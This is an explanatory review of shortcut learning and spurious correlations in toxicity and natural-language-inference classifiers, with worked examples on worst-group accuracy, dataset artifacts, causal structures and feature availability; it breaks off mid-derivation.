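# Spurious shortcut correlations in text classification and the evaluation of language models under distribution shift

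## What a shortcut is and why average accuracy hides it

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text. It usually learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, and its developers then report how often it labels unseen examples correctly. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) described a systematic error in one classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, on detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced the error to the training data, where the word "gay" was much more common in toxic comments than in comments overall, so the models had come to associate the word itself with toxicity.

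The word "gay" acted here as a *shortcut*, or *cue*, meaning a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the model is meant to detect. The link between the word and the label is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in one dataset but need not hold where people use the model. In the usual notation, *x* is the text, *y* the correct label and *a* the cue. For example, *a* = 1 might mean that a comment mentions an identity group, and *a* = 0 that it does not. The cue and the label are correlated when P(*y* = toxic | *a* = 1), the share of toxic comments among those with a mention, differs from P(*y* = toxic), the share among all comments. That difference alone does not make the correlation spurious. The word "moron" also predicts toxicity, but it is fine for a classifier to learn that link. A person has to decide which correlations are spurious, based on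 what the task is meant to measure.

Ordinary training has no access to that decision. The standard procedure, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *yᵢ*), where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. The model can therefore use any feature that lowers the average. A toy case in He He's talk *Hard battles and easy victories in robustifying NLP models* (2022) has three favourable film reviews that end in an exclamation mark and three unfavourable ones that do not. "Favourable if it ends in an exclamation mark" and "favourable if it recommends the film" fit all six equally well. The two rules give different predictions only on a review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!"

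Whether anyone notices a shortcut depends on the test data. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) writes this as P_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_test(*x*, *y*). Test data are *in-distribution* if they are drawn the same way as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if they are not. Developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test parts. The test part then contains the same spurious correlations, so a model that uses them still scores well.

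### The general idea

The problem predates modern language models and also occurs outside text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures that researchers had described under separate names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was responding to its handler's involuntary signals. Most of the paper's examples come from computer vision. An image classifier recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

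Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a toy experiment. They trained a small network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned location rather than shape. They sort decision rules into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also work on in-distribution test data, and only some of those still work out of distribution. A shortcut rule fails at the last step. (They use "shortcut" for the whole decision rule, while researchers working on text often use it for the feature the rule relies on.) They also point out that the training pictures alone could not show which rule the network's makers intended.

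### A worked example

An invented set of 1,000 comments shows how high average accuracy can hide a shortcut. In this set, 100 comments are toxic, and 50 of those mention an identity group. Of the 900 non-toxic comments, 30 mention one. Suppose a classifier has learned only to flag every comment that mentions an identity group.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide a dataset into *groups*, one for each combination of cue and label. The same division works here.

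| Group | Original data | After the shift | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions an identity | 50 | 8 | right |
| Toxic, no mention | 50 | 92 | wrong |
| Non-toxic, mentions an identity | 30 | 72 | wrong |
| Non-toxic, no mention | 870 | 828 | right |
| **Accuracy of the rule** | **92%** | **83.6%** | |

On the original data, the rule classifies 50 + 870 = 920 comments correctly, or 92%. A classifier that never flags anything gets 900 right, so the rule looks like an improvement. But it misclassifies all 30 harmless mentions. Because those comments make up only 3% of the data, getting them all wrong lowers average accuracy by just three points. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is zero.

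Now suppose mentions become independent of toxicity, as might happen if the classifier moved to a forum where people routinely discuss identity. There are still 100 toxic comments and 80 mentions, but only a tenth of the mentions, 8, are toxic and the other 72 are harmless. The rule is right on 8 + 828 = 836 comments, or 83.6%, which is worse than the 90% from never flagging. It also flags 72 harmless comments, up from 30.

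The rule and its accuracy within each group are the same before and after the shift; only the sizes of the groups have changed. Average accuracy is a weighted sum, Σ *q*_g × acc_g, in which *q*_g is the share of the data in group *g* and acc_g is the model's accuracy there, so a good average under one set of shares is weak evidence of a good average under another. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on the average under any set of shares, since a weighted average cannot fall below the smallest value being averaged. Sagawa and colleagues rely on the same fact when they train against the worst case, because the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups is the loss on the single worst group. A second invented classifier, which is right on 92% of the comments in each of the four groups, matches the rule's average accuracy on the original test set and still scores 92% after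 the shift. The worst-group bound, however, covers only the groups that somebody thought to define, and it assumes that the comments inside each group stay much the same.

### Toxicity detection and natural language inference

Real toxicity classifiers show a pattern much like the invented one in the opening case. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used ERM to train BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on CivilComments-WILDS, a benchmark of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. The model's accuracy was 92.6% on average and 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent some five million queries to five commercial moderation services during 2024 and found that these also often relied on identity terms such as "black". In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about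 Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The effect of such errors on people depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues note that a site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to write about being gay, whereas a site that sends them to reviewers first may publish those same comments sooner.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "The woman is selling sweets to the kids" entails "The woman is selling sweets". The best-known cues in NLI training data are negation words in the hypothesis, which are correlated with contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences, which is correlated with entailment. Sagawa and colleagues split MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, into six groups by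 label and by whether "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" was present. The smallest group was entailment with a negation word, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group, although it had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. The standard test for reliance on word overlap is HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which guessing from overlap fails. For example, "The lawyer was seen by the judge" shares nearly all its words with "The lawyer saw the judge" but does not entail it. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored about 52% on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%.

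Negation makes NLI the more difficult of the two cases. He He's talk separates cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are necessary but not sufficient. Whether a review mentions *Titanic* should not affect whether it is classified as favourable. Negation is the second kind of cue. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" does not, so a model has to use the word "don't" without predicting contradiction from it alone. Identity terms can be either kind of cue, depending on the task. They are irrelevant to whether a comment is rude, but many definitions of hate speech depend on whether the target is a protected group, and a classifier that applies such a definition has to take some account of who the target is.

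### Three claims that need separate evidence

"This classifier has a shortcut problem" can mean that a cue correlates with the label in the data, that the model relies on the cue, or that this reliance causes errors after the data distribution shifts. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Counting can show that a cue correlates with a label in the dataset, but not whether a model has learned to rely on it. Ravuru and Srivastava found that MultiNLI pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had ten times the odds of being labelled contradictions that other pairs had. They tested reliance with *counterfactual edits*, minimal rewrites that removed a cue without changing the correct label, and measured how far the model's prediction moved. They could not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa, a later model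 of the same type, relied on this very strong cue. Three weaker cues for contradiction changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Reliance therefore depends on both the model and the cue. It also varies between tasks. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, some 22 points above BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's.

Whether a model that relies on a shortcut makes more errors after a shift depends on the new data as well as on the model. If the cue still correlates with the label, average accuracy may not fall, though the model's errors affect people who mention the cue harmlessly both before and after the shift. A fall in accuracy also does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since the new texts may be harder or their annotators may have applied a different standard. To attribute the drop to the cue, one has to show that the extra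 errors occur in texts where the cue points to the wrong label.

### Two kinds of shift

In the invented example, the groups stayed the same and only their proportions changed. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, call this a *subpopulation shift*. They describe the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution and its own weight. In a subpopulation shift, the weights change but every domain in the test data also occurs in training. They treat CivilComments-WILDS this way, with demographic mentions defining the domains, and judge a model by its performance on the worst domain. Their other main setting is *domain generalization*, in which the test domains do not occur in training, as when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital. A classifier trained on Wikipedia's discussion pages and then used on a newspaper's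 comment section would be another example. The weighted sum from the worked example helps little in this setting, because the accuracy within each group may change along with the shares. Some real cases combine both kinds of shift.

A shortcut can keep working in a new domain. MultiNLI has one test set from the genres in its training data and another from genres that the training data leave out. Ravuru and Srivastava trained one BERT model with a method meant to weaken its dependence on negation. It scored 83.6% on the familiar genres, 84.1% on the new ones and 59.6% on HANS. Presumably the cues carried over to the new genres because crowd workers had written all the hypotheses under similar instructions. If the developers had tested only on new genres, they would have concluded that the model was robust. Koh and colleagues likewise left several datasets out of their collection, including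 Yelp reviews split by user and by date, because a real shift produced no appreciable drop in performance.

### Models that nobody trained on the task

Many classifiers are now large language models that are given a description of the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, but are not trained on the task itself. This leaves no labelled training set in which to count cues, and makes it less clear what the data have shifted *from*, a question that He He's talk left open. The description may even remove part of the shortcut problem. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from the observation that a sentence of plain English can separate the intended rule from a misleading one, which a handful of labelled examples may fail to do.

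Examples in the prompt can still mislead models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys a growing literature on how this happens. In NLI, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) found that when the prompt contained a single example, that example's label significantly changed the performance of most models.

Identity terms also matter when the prompt contains no examples. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current models hateful and harmless sentences in which only the identity term varied. All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on hateful and on harmless text. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and the gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points.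 The older error of flagging harmless mentions largely disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's gap went from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the identity term, but it doesn't show where the models picked up that dependence, because nobody outside the companies can count the words in the models' training data.

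## Tracing how a cue came to match the label

Researchers can count the words in a public training set and investigate how a cue came to match the label. Work on toxicity and NLI has found four sources of such correlations: what people write about a group, which examples the collectors picked, how annotators judged them, and how crowd workers wrote them. The source affects what happens to the correlation after a distribution shift. A correlation caused by the instructions given to one set of crowd workers should disappear in text from elsewhere, but one caused by people online attacking a certain group may well persist on other websites, at a different strength.

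### What people write about a group

Dixon and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. A classifier needs the reverse quantity, the share of comments with the word that are toxic, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

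The toxic share of 9.6% comes from the test set, a sample of the same data, so the calculation assumes that the training comments were toxic about as often. The published percentages are also rounded, so the true share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" could be from about 48% to 68%. Even the low end is about five times the base rate. If the share was 58%, a model using only the presence of "gay" would make the fewest errors by labeling every comment with the word toxic, although about 270 of the roughly 640 such comments were harmless.

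Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and published figures for 13 of them. The last column here shows the same calculation for eight terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
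| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Only some identity terms are therefore cues for toxicity. Comments containing "black" or "white" are toxic at close to the base rate, and those containing "bisexual" are toxic less often, though there are only about 40 of them. Length is also a cue, because toxic comments tend to be shorter. A short comment that contains "gay" therefore has two features associated with toxicity. When the team later added harmless text to weaken the link between identity terms and the toxic label, they had to balance it by length as well as by term.

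A second large corpus, Civil Comments, shows a similar pattern. It is the source of CivilComments-WILDS and holds the archive of a comment-hosting company that closed in 2017. Ten or more annotators rated each comment, and Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, counted a comment as toxic if more than half of them did. By that standard, 7.99% of all comments were toxic. The figure was 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.1% for men, 21.1% for transgender people, 22.6% for heterosexual people and 28.3% for homosexual people. Annotators checked only about 450,000 of the two million comments for identities, so these rates are safer to compare with each other than with the overall rate.

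Heterosexuality is the odd case. The word was slightly rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, but Civil Comments posts about the topic had nearly three times the average toxicity. The difference may be partly due to method, since the Wikipedia team counted words and the Civil Comments team relied on annotators' judgement of whom a comment was about. But a classifier trained on one site would still learn a link between heterosexuality and toxicity that is weaker, or reversed, on the other.

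### Which examples the collectors picked

Wikipedia and Civil Comments at least began as everything people had posted, but hateful posts are rare, so collectors often search for them instead. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines two widely used Twitter corpora. One was collected starting from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary, and 83% of its 24,783 tweets were labeled "hate speech" or "offensive". The other contains about 100,000 tweets selected in several rounds of sampling, and 32% of them were labeled "hateful" or "abusive". Neither share is a good estimate of how common such tweets are on Twitter. Searching for particular words also determines which harmless tweets are included, because they too must usually contain a listed word.

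The sampling changes which cues are strong. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured correlations with the toxic label in the larger corpus after dropping spam. The correlation was 0.67 for swear words and 0.04 for neutral mentions of minority identities. A correlation coefficient stays small when a feature is rare, and only 4.4% of the training tweets contained such a mention. Here, 0.04 corresponds to a toxicity rate about ten percentage points higher among tweets with a mention than among the rest. Identity mentions are therefore still a cue in this corpus, though a much weaker one than "gay" was on Wikipedia.

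### Who judges the comments

A cue can also enter through the labels. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among African Americans, and some of its everyday expressions look rude to outsiders. AAE speakers understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as harmless, but Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity tool, gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be AAE. That likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the HateBase corpus and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other corpus. A classifier they trained on the HateBase corpus labeled 46% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber,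 2019) reports systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

These correlations do not establish that the annotators were at fault. The search terms, for example, may have pulled in unusually abusive AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore had three groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets with different information. One group saw only the text, another was also told the likely dialect, and the third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers who saw only the text said yes 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted to think about race. At least part of the correlation therefore comes from annotators who misjudge, or do not consider, who is speaking. It is harder to say how much, because three quarters of the workers were white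 and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Ratings also vary with the rater. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same Civil Comments posts: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Many of the posts were about these groups, and ratings of identity-related comments differed by a statistically significant amount depending on the pool. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), white raters and liberal raters judged AAE tweets slightly more racist than merely vulgar tweets, while Black raters and conservative raters did not. Using expert annotators does not solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues cite a classifier trained on expert labels that called Black-aligned tweets sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned ones.

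This makes the dialect cue harder to classify as spurious than the word "gay". Nearly everyone agrees that "I am a gay man" is not toxic, so the model's error is clear. With dialect, similar annotators usually label both the training and test data, so a model that learns to misread dialect as they do scores well on both. Calling the correlation spurious requires deciding whose judgement the label should represent.

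### How crowd workers wrote the examples

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the best-known NLI datasets, including SNLI, a 2015 dataset based on photo captions, and the later MultiNLI. Given a premise, they were asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether the workers had left traces of the label in their sentences. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without a premise there is nothing to entail or contradict, so the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34% to 35%. It scored 67% on SNLI and 52% to 54% on MultiNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that an earlier team found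 that models without the premise did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

The cues suggest that workers used simple strategies to write many sentences quickly. To write something that must be true, they made the premise vaguer, calling a dog an "animal" or a guitar an "instrument". For something that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose. For a contradiction, they negated the premise or wrote that the people in it were "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The guidelines may have prompted some of these strategies. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true hypothesis and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly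 associated with entailment in SNLI.

Length and overlap have a similar origin. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, which suggests that workers often just deleted words from the premise. HANS tests for this overlap cue. Even the most predictive words are infrequent, so no single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67% accuracy, which comes from many small habits combined.

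Zhou and colleagues say that NLI cues are mostly by-products of making the dataset, whereas cues in toxicity data have roots in how people treat one another. This is a fair generalization, but the HateBase search and the dialect experiment show that the makers of toxicity datasets also add cues.

### Three causal structures

The four routes describe where in the process a cue arises. Causal diagrams describe the same events more abstractly, as arrows between the label *Y*, a hidden property *Z* that should not affect the prediction, and the words in which *Z* shows up. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) develops much of this framework for text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define three mechanisms and builds an artificial version of each to test a training method.

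*The label generates the cue* (*Y* → *Z* → words). For example, a crowd worker who has to write a contradiction tends to use "not". Grunenwald and colleagues created such a cue artificially by inserting "pine" or "ash" before small words such as "the" and "a" in film descriptions, with one word standing for thrillers and the other for romances. "The detective finds a body" might become "pine the detective finds pine a body". The inserted word matched the genre 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and never in the test data.

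*A hidden common cause produces both the label and the cue* (*Y* ← *U* → *Z* → words). In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a classifier predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote reviews helpful more often. "Loved it!" then predicts helpfulness, even though the cheerful tone did not cause the votes. Here *U* is the type of product. Similarly, a news story about a same-sex wedding might attract both comments that contain "gay" and readers who want to insult someone.

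*Selection links the label and the property* (*Y* → *S* ← *Z*) when both affect whether an example enters the dataset (*S*). Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high score in the collection but not outside it. The effect can be drastic, as the invented forum where mentions of an identity are independent of toxicity shows. Of its 1,000 comments, 100 are toxic, 80 contain a mention, and 8 are both. Suppose a collector keeps only the 172 comments that are toxic or contain a mention. All 92 without a mention are toxic, compared with 8 of the 80 with one, so selection alone has made a mention strong evidence that a comment is harmless.

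Cleaning a dataset also selects examples, which can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would be left in neutral and entailed examples and become a cue for those labels.

Real cases seldom fit one diagram. Because NLI workers knew the label before they wrote, negation looks like a cue that the label generated. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* instead suggests selection bias as a source of such cues, which makes sense if the workers' sentences are seen as a skewed sample of all the sentences that could contradict a premise. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation does not track contradiction in text produced under more natural conditions, which fits both accounts. For toxicity, even the direction of the arrow between text and label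 is debatable. An annotator reads the comment and then labels it, so the text causes the label. But a commenter who set out to insult someone had something like the label in mind before typing.

The choice of diagram has practical consequences. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant if changing *Z* and nothing else never changes its output: *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)), where *X*(*z*) is the text as it would have been had *Z* taken the value *z*. Ordinary data do not contain such pairs, so the paper derives conditions that an invariant predictor must meet and that one can check on ordinary data. If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label and a hidden common cause is the only other link, predictions must be independent of *Z* across all examples. (Selection calls for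 the same-label condition again, provided the association is *purely spurious*, meaning that once *Z* is known, the part of the text that *Z* does not influence is enough to estimate the label.)

A classifier can meet one condition and fail the other. A toxicity classifier that made no errors on the Wikipedia comments would flag all of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones, with or without "gay", so it would meet the same-label condition. But it would also flag 58% of the comments with "gay" and about 9% of the others, so it would fail the condition across all examples. Someone who trained a model to meet that condition on such data would have to give up accuracy. Even meeting the right condition doesn't prove invariance, which has to hold for each text and not just on average.

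### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. That includes "moron", which has so far counted as a legitimate sign of toxicity, as well as "gay", which has counted as a spurious one. Their example is "amazing", which usually accompanies praise in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and judges the whole sentence. The correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way rather than anything about understanding English. They therefore define a *competency problem* as one in which *P*(*y* | *xᵢ*) is uniform for every single feature *xᵢ*, so that with two labels, each word should appear with each label half the time.

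They then model how a dataset departs from this ideal. Imagine that a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever word *i* turns up with the negative label, the person throws the example away with probability *rᵢ* and draws again. In the resulting dataset the share of positive labels among examples with the word is

*P*(positive | word *i*) = 1 / (2 − *rᵢ*).

With no rejection this is one half, at *rᵢ* = 0.5 it is two thirds, and as *rᵢ* approaches 1 so does this value. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and only makes it easier to detect. Employing more annotators helps to the extent that their biases differ and cancel out, but it does not reduce biases they share, such as those from common instructions. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the result looks similar, not that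 people actually reject examples like this.

For the Wikipedia data, the model starts from a toxic share of 9.6% instead of one half. Discarding about 92% of the harmless comments that contain "gay" would then raise the toxic share among comments with that word to 58%.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlations between words and labels can arise in different ways, and that only some of them should be called spurious. Sentences in the paper's toy language have a food, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". In one version, reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi by an amount α, so a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2 (80% when α = 0.6). But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment. The correlation is therefore spurious in the ordinary causal sense, and α could be negative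 in another town.

Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", by contrast, reverses the sentiment. "Delicious" would still be uninformative on its own if people wrote "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". For both the verb and the adjective to be uninformative in the toy language, reviewers would have to negate half of their sentences, whatever their opinion. No one writes that way, so almost any real corpus violates the competency condition, even if its collectors did nothing wrong. Even in the perfectly balanced corpus, where neither word alone predicts the label, changing either one still reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be causally spurious, and that telling which correlations are dangerous requires knowledge of the task.

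*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two quantities to distinguish irrelevant cues from those that are necessary but insufficient for the label. The *probability of necessity* is how likely the label is to change when another fitting word replaces the original, in examples that have both the word and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is how likely adding the word is to produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation in NLI has high necessity and low sufficiency. Without "not", "The differential will not grow" would no longer contradict a premise about growth, but adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often fails to produce a contradiction. Word overlap also has high necessity and low sufficiency. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the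 actor", and swapping in almost any other noun or verb breaks the entailment, yet many pairs with full overlap are not entailments.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that, read strictly, this makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, because context can modify anything. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is useful for sorting reviews correctly, but they object to treating success with such words as evidence that a machine understands language. The competency condition is therefore a reasonable ideal for a test of understanding, but it is too broad as a rule for what a deployed classifier may use, since a toxicity filter that got no information from "moron" would be a worse filter.

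The replies give the more useful guidance for the running examples. The word "gay" has low necessity and low sufficiency for toxicity, so a toxicity classifier should give the same answer with and without it, except in phrases such as "that's so gay", where the word is the insult. It would be a mistake to require an NLI model to give the same answer with and without negation.

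## Judging whether training will pick up the cue

Whether a model learns to rely on a cue such as the word "gay" depends on how well the cue predicts the label, how easily the model can represent it, how many training examples contradict it, and what the model learned before training on labeled data.

### How the cue gets ahead

An invented training set has 1,000 examples, half positive and half negative. The intended feature points to the correct label in all of them, and a cue points to it in 900. Both the feature and the cue are numbers, +1 when they point to the positive label and −1 when they point to the negative. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so the model first gives every correct label a probability *p* of 0.5.

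In each training step, every example pushes on the weights with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. When *p* is 0.5 for every example, the 1,000 examples push towards the intended feature with a total force of 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. For the cue, 900 examples push towards it and 100 push away, which leaves a net force of 900 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5 = 400. The 100 counterexamples are too few to stop the model from adopting the cue, but the intended feature gains weight faster.

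Now suppose the cue is easier to represent and enters the sum as ±3. The push on its weight triples to 1,200, and each unit of weight moves the sum three times as far. The cue's influence on the prediction therefore grows at a rate of 3,600, compared with 500 for the intended feature. The model soon relies almost entirely on the cue. If it uses only the cue, it does best by giving a probability of 0.9 to the label the cue points to, which cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33.

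At that point, each of the 900 examples that fit the cue pushes with a force of 0.1, and each of the 100 counterexamples pushes with a force of 0.9. The total push towards the intended feature has dropped from 500 to 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.9 = 180, and half of it comes from the counterexamples. A model with just these two weights can fit the counterexamples only by shifting to the intended feature, and it will with enough training. A large network can instead memorize each counterexample from incidental details of its wording, which leaves little push away from the cue.

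Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured these pushes in a classifier trained on CivilComments-WILDS, with toxic comments about Black people as the counterexamples. The push from the majority of examples quickly fell almost to zero. The push from the counterexamples started high and eventually fell too.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) names the two quantities in this example. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, here 90% for the cue. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, here the factor of three.

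They trained small networks on artificial data with two features and varied predictiveness and availability separately. Because the features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier made some use of the less predictive one, so they measured how much more each network relied on the cue than that classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied too much on a cue that was less predictive than the intended feature, and deeper networks did this more.

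Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that wide two-layer networks have the bias when they use ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, but not when they are linear. An image classifier behaved similarly when the cue was a shape that took up more of the picture than the shape it was meant to use.

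A cue's predictivity and availability are harder to separate in a trained network than in an artificial dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found that models often, but not always, did worse when the level of spurious correlation was 90% rather than 10%.

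### Feature strength in text

In 2026, researchers tested availability in text with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They made two features equally predictive, so that only availability could determine which one the classifier used. In one case, every training passage in the first class was Spanish computer code and every passage in the second was English prose. When they gave the classifier Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

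They repeated this with 37 features in 663 pairs. For each pair they averaged, over the two mixed kinds of passage, the log-odds that the classifier gave to one feature's answer over the other's. They found that one number per feature, its *strength* *s*, roughly predicts this margin:

margin of *A* over *B* ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B.

The difference in strength between two features predicts which one wins, much as chess ratings predict results. To check the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time and estimated the strengths from the rest. The formula picked the winner in 92.4% of pairs when they *fine-tuned* the model, meaning that they continued to train its weights on the labeled passages. The figure was 96.5% for *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read the internal activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. The language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters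 with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them is especially vulnerable to shortcuts.

Probes and fine-tuned models ranked the features only partly alike, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The behaviour of probes has a simple explanation. Suppose feature *A* shifts a passage's average activation by +*d*_A or −*d*_A, and *B* shifts it by +*d*_B or −*d*_B. When the two always occur together in training, the classes differ along the direction *d*_A + *d*_B, and the probe learns that direction. A mixed passage, with *A* positive and *B* negative, then gets the score

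(*d*_A + *d*_B) · (*d*_A − *d*_B) = |*d*_A|² − |*d*_B|².

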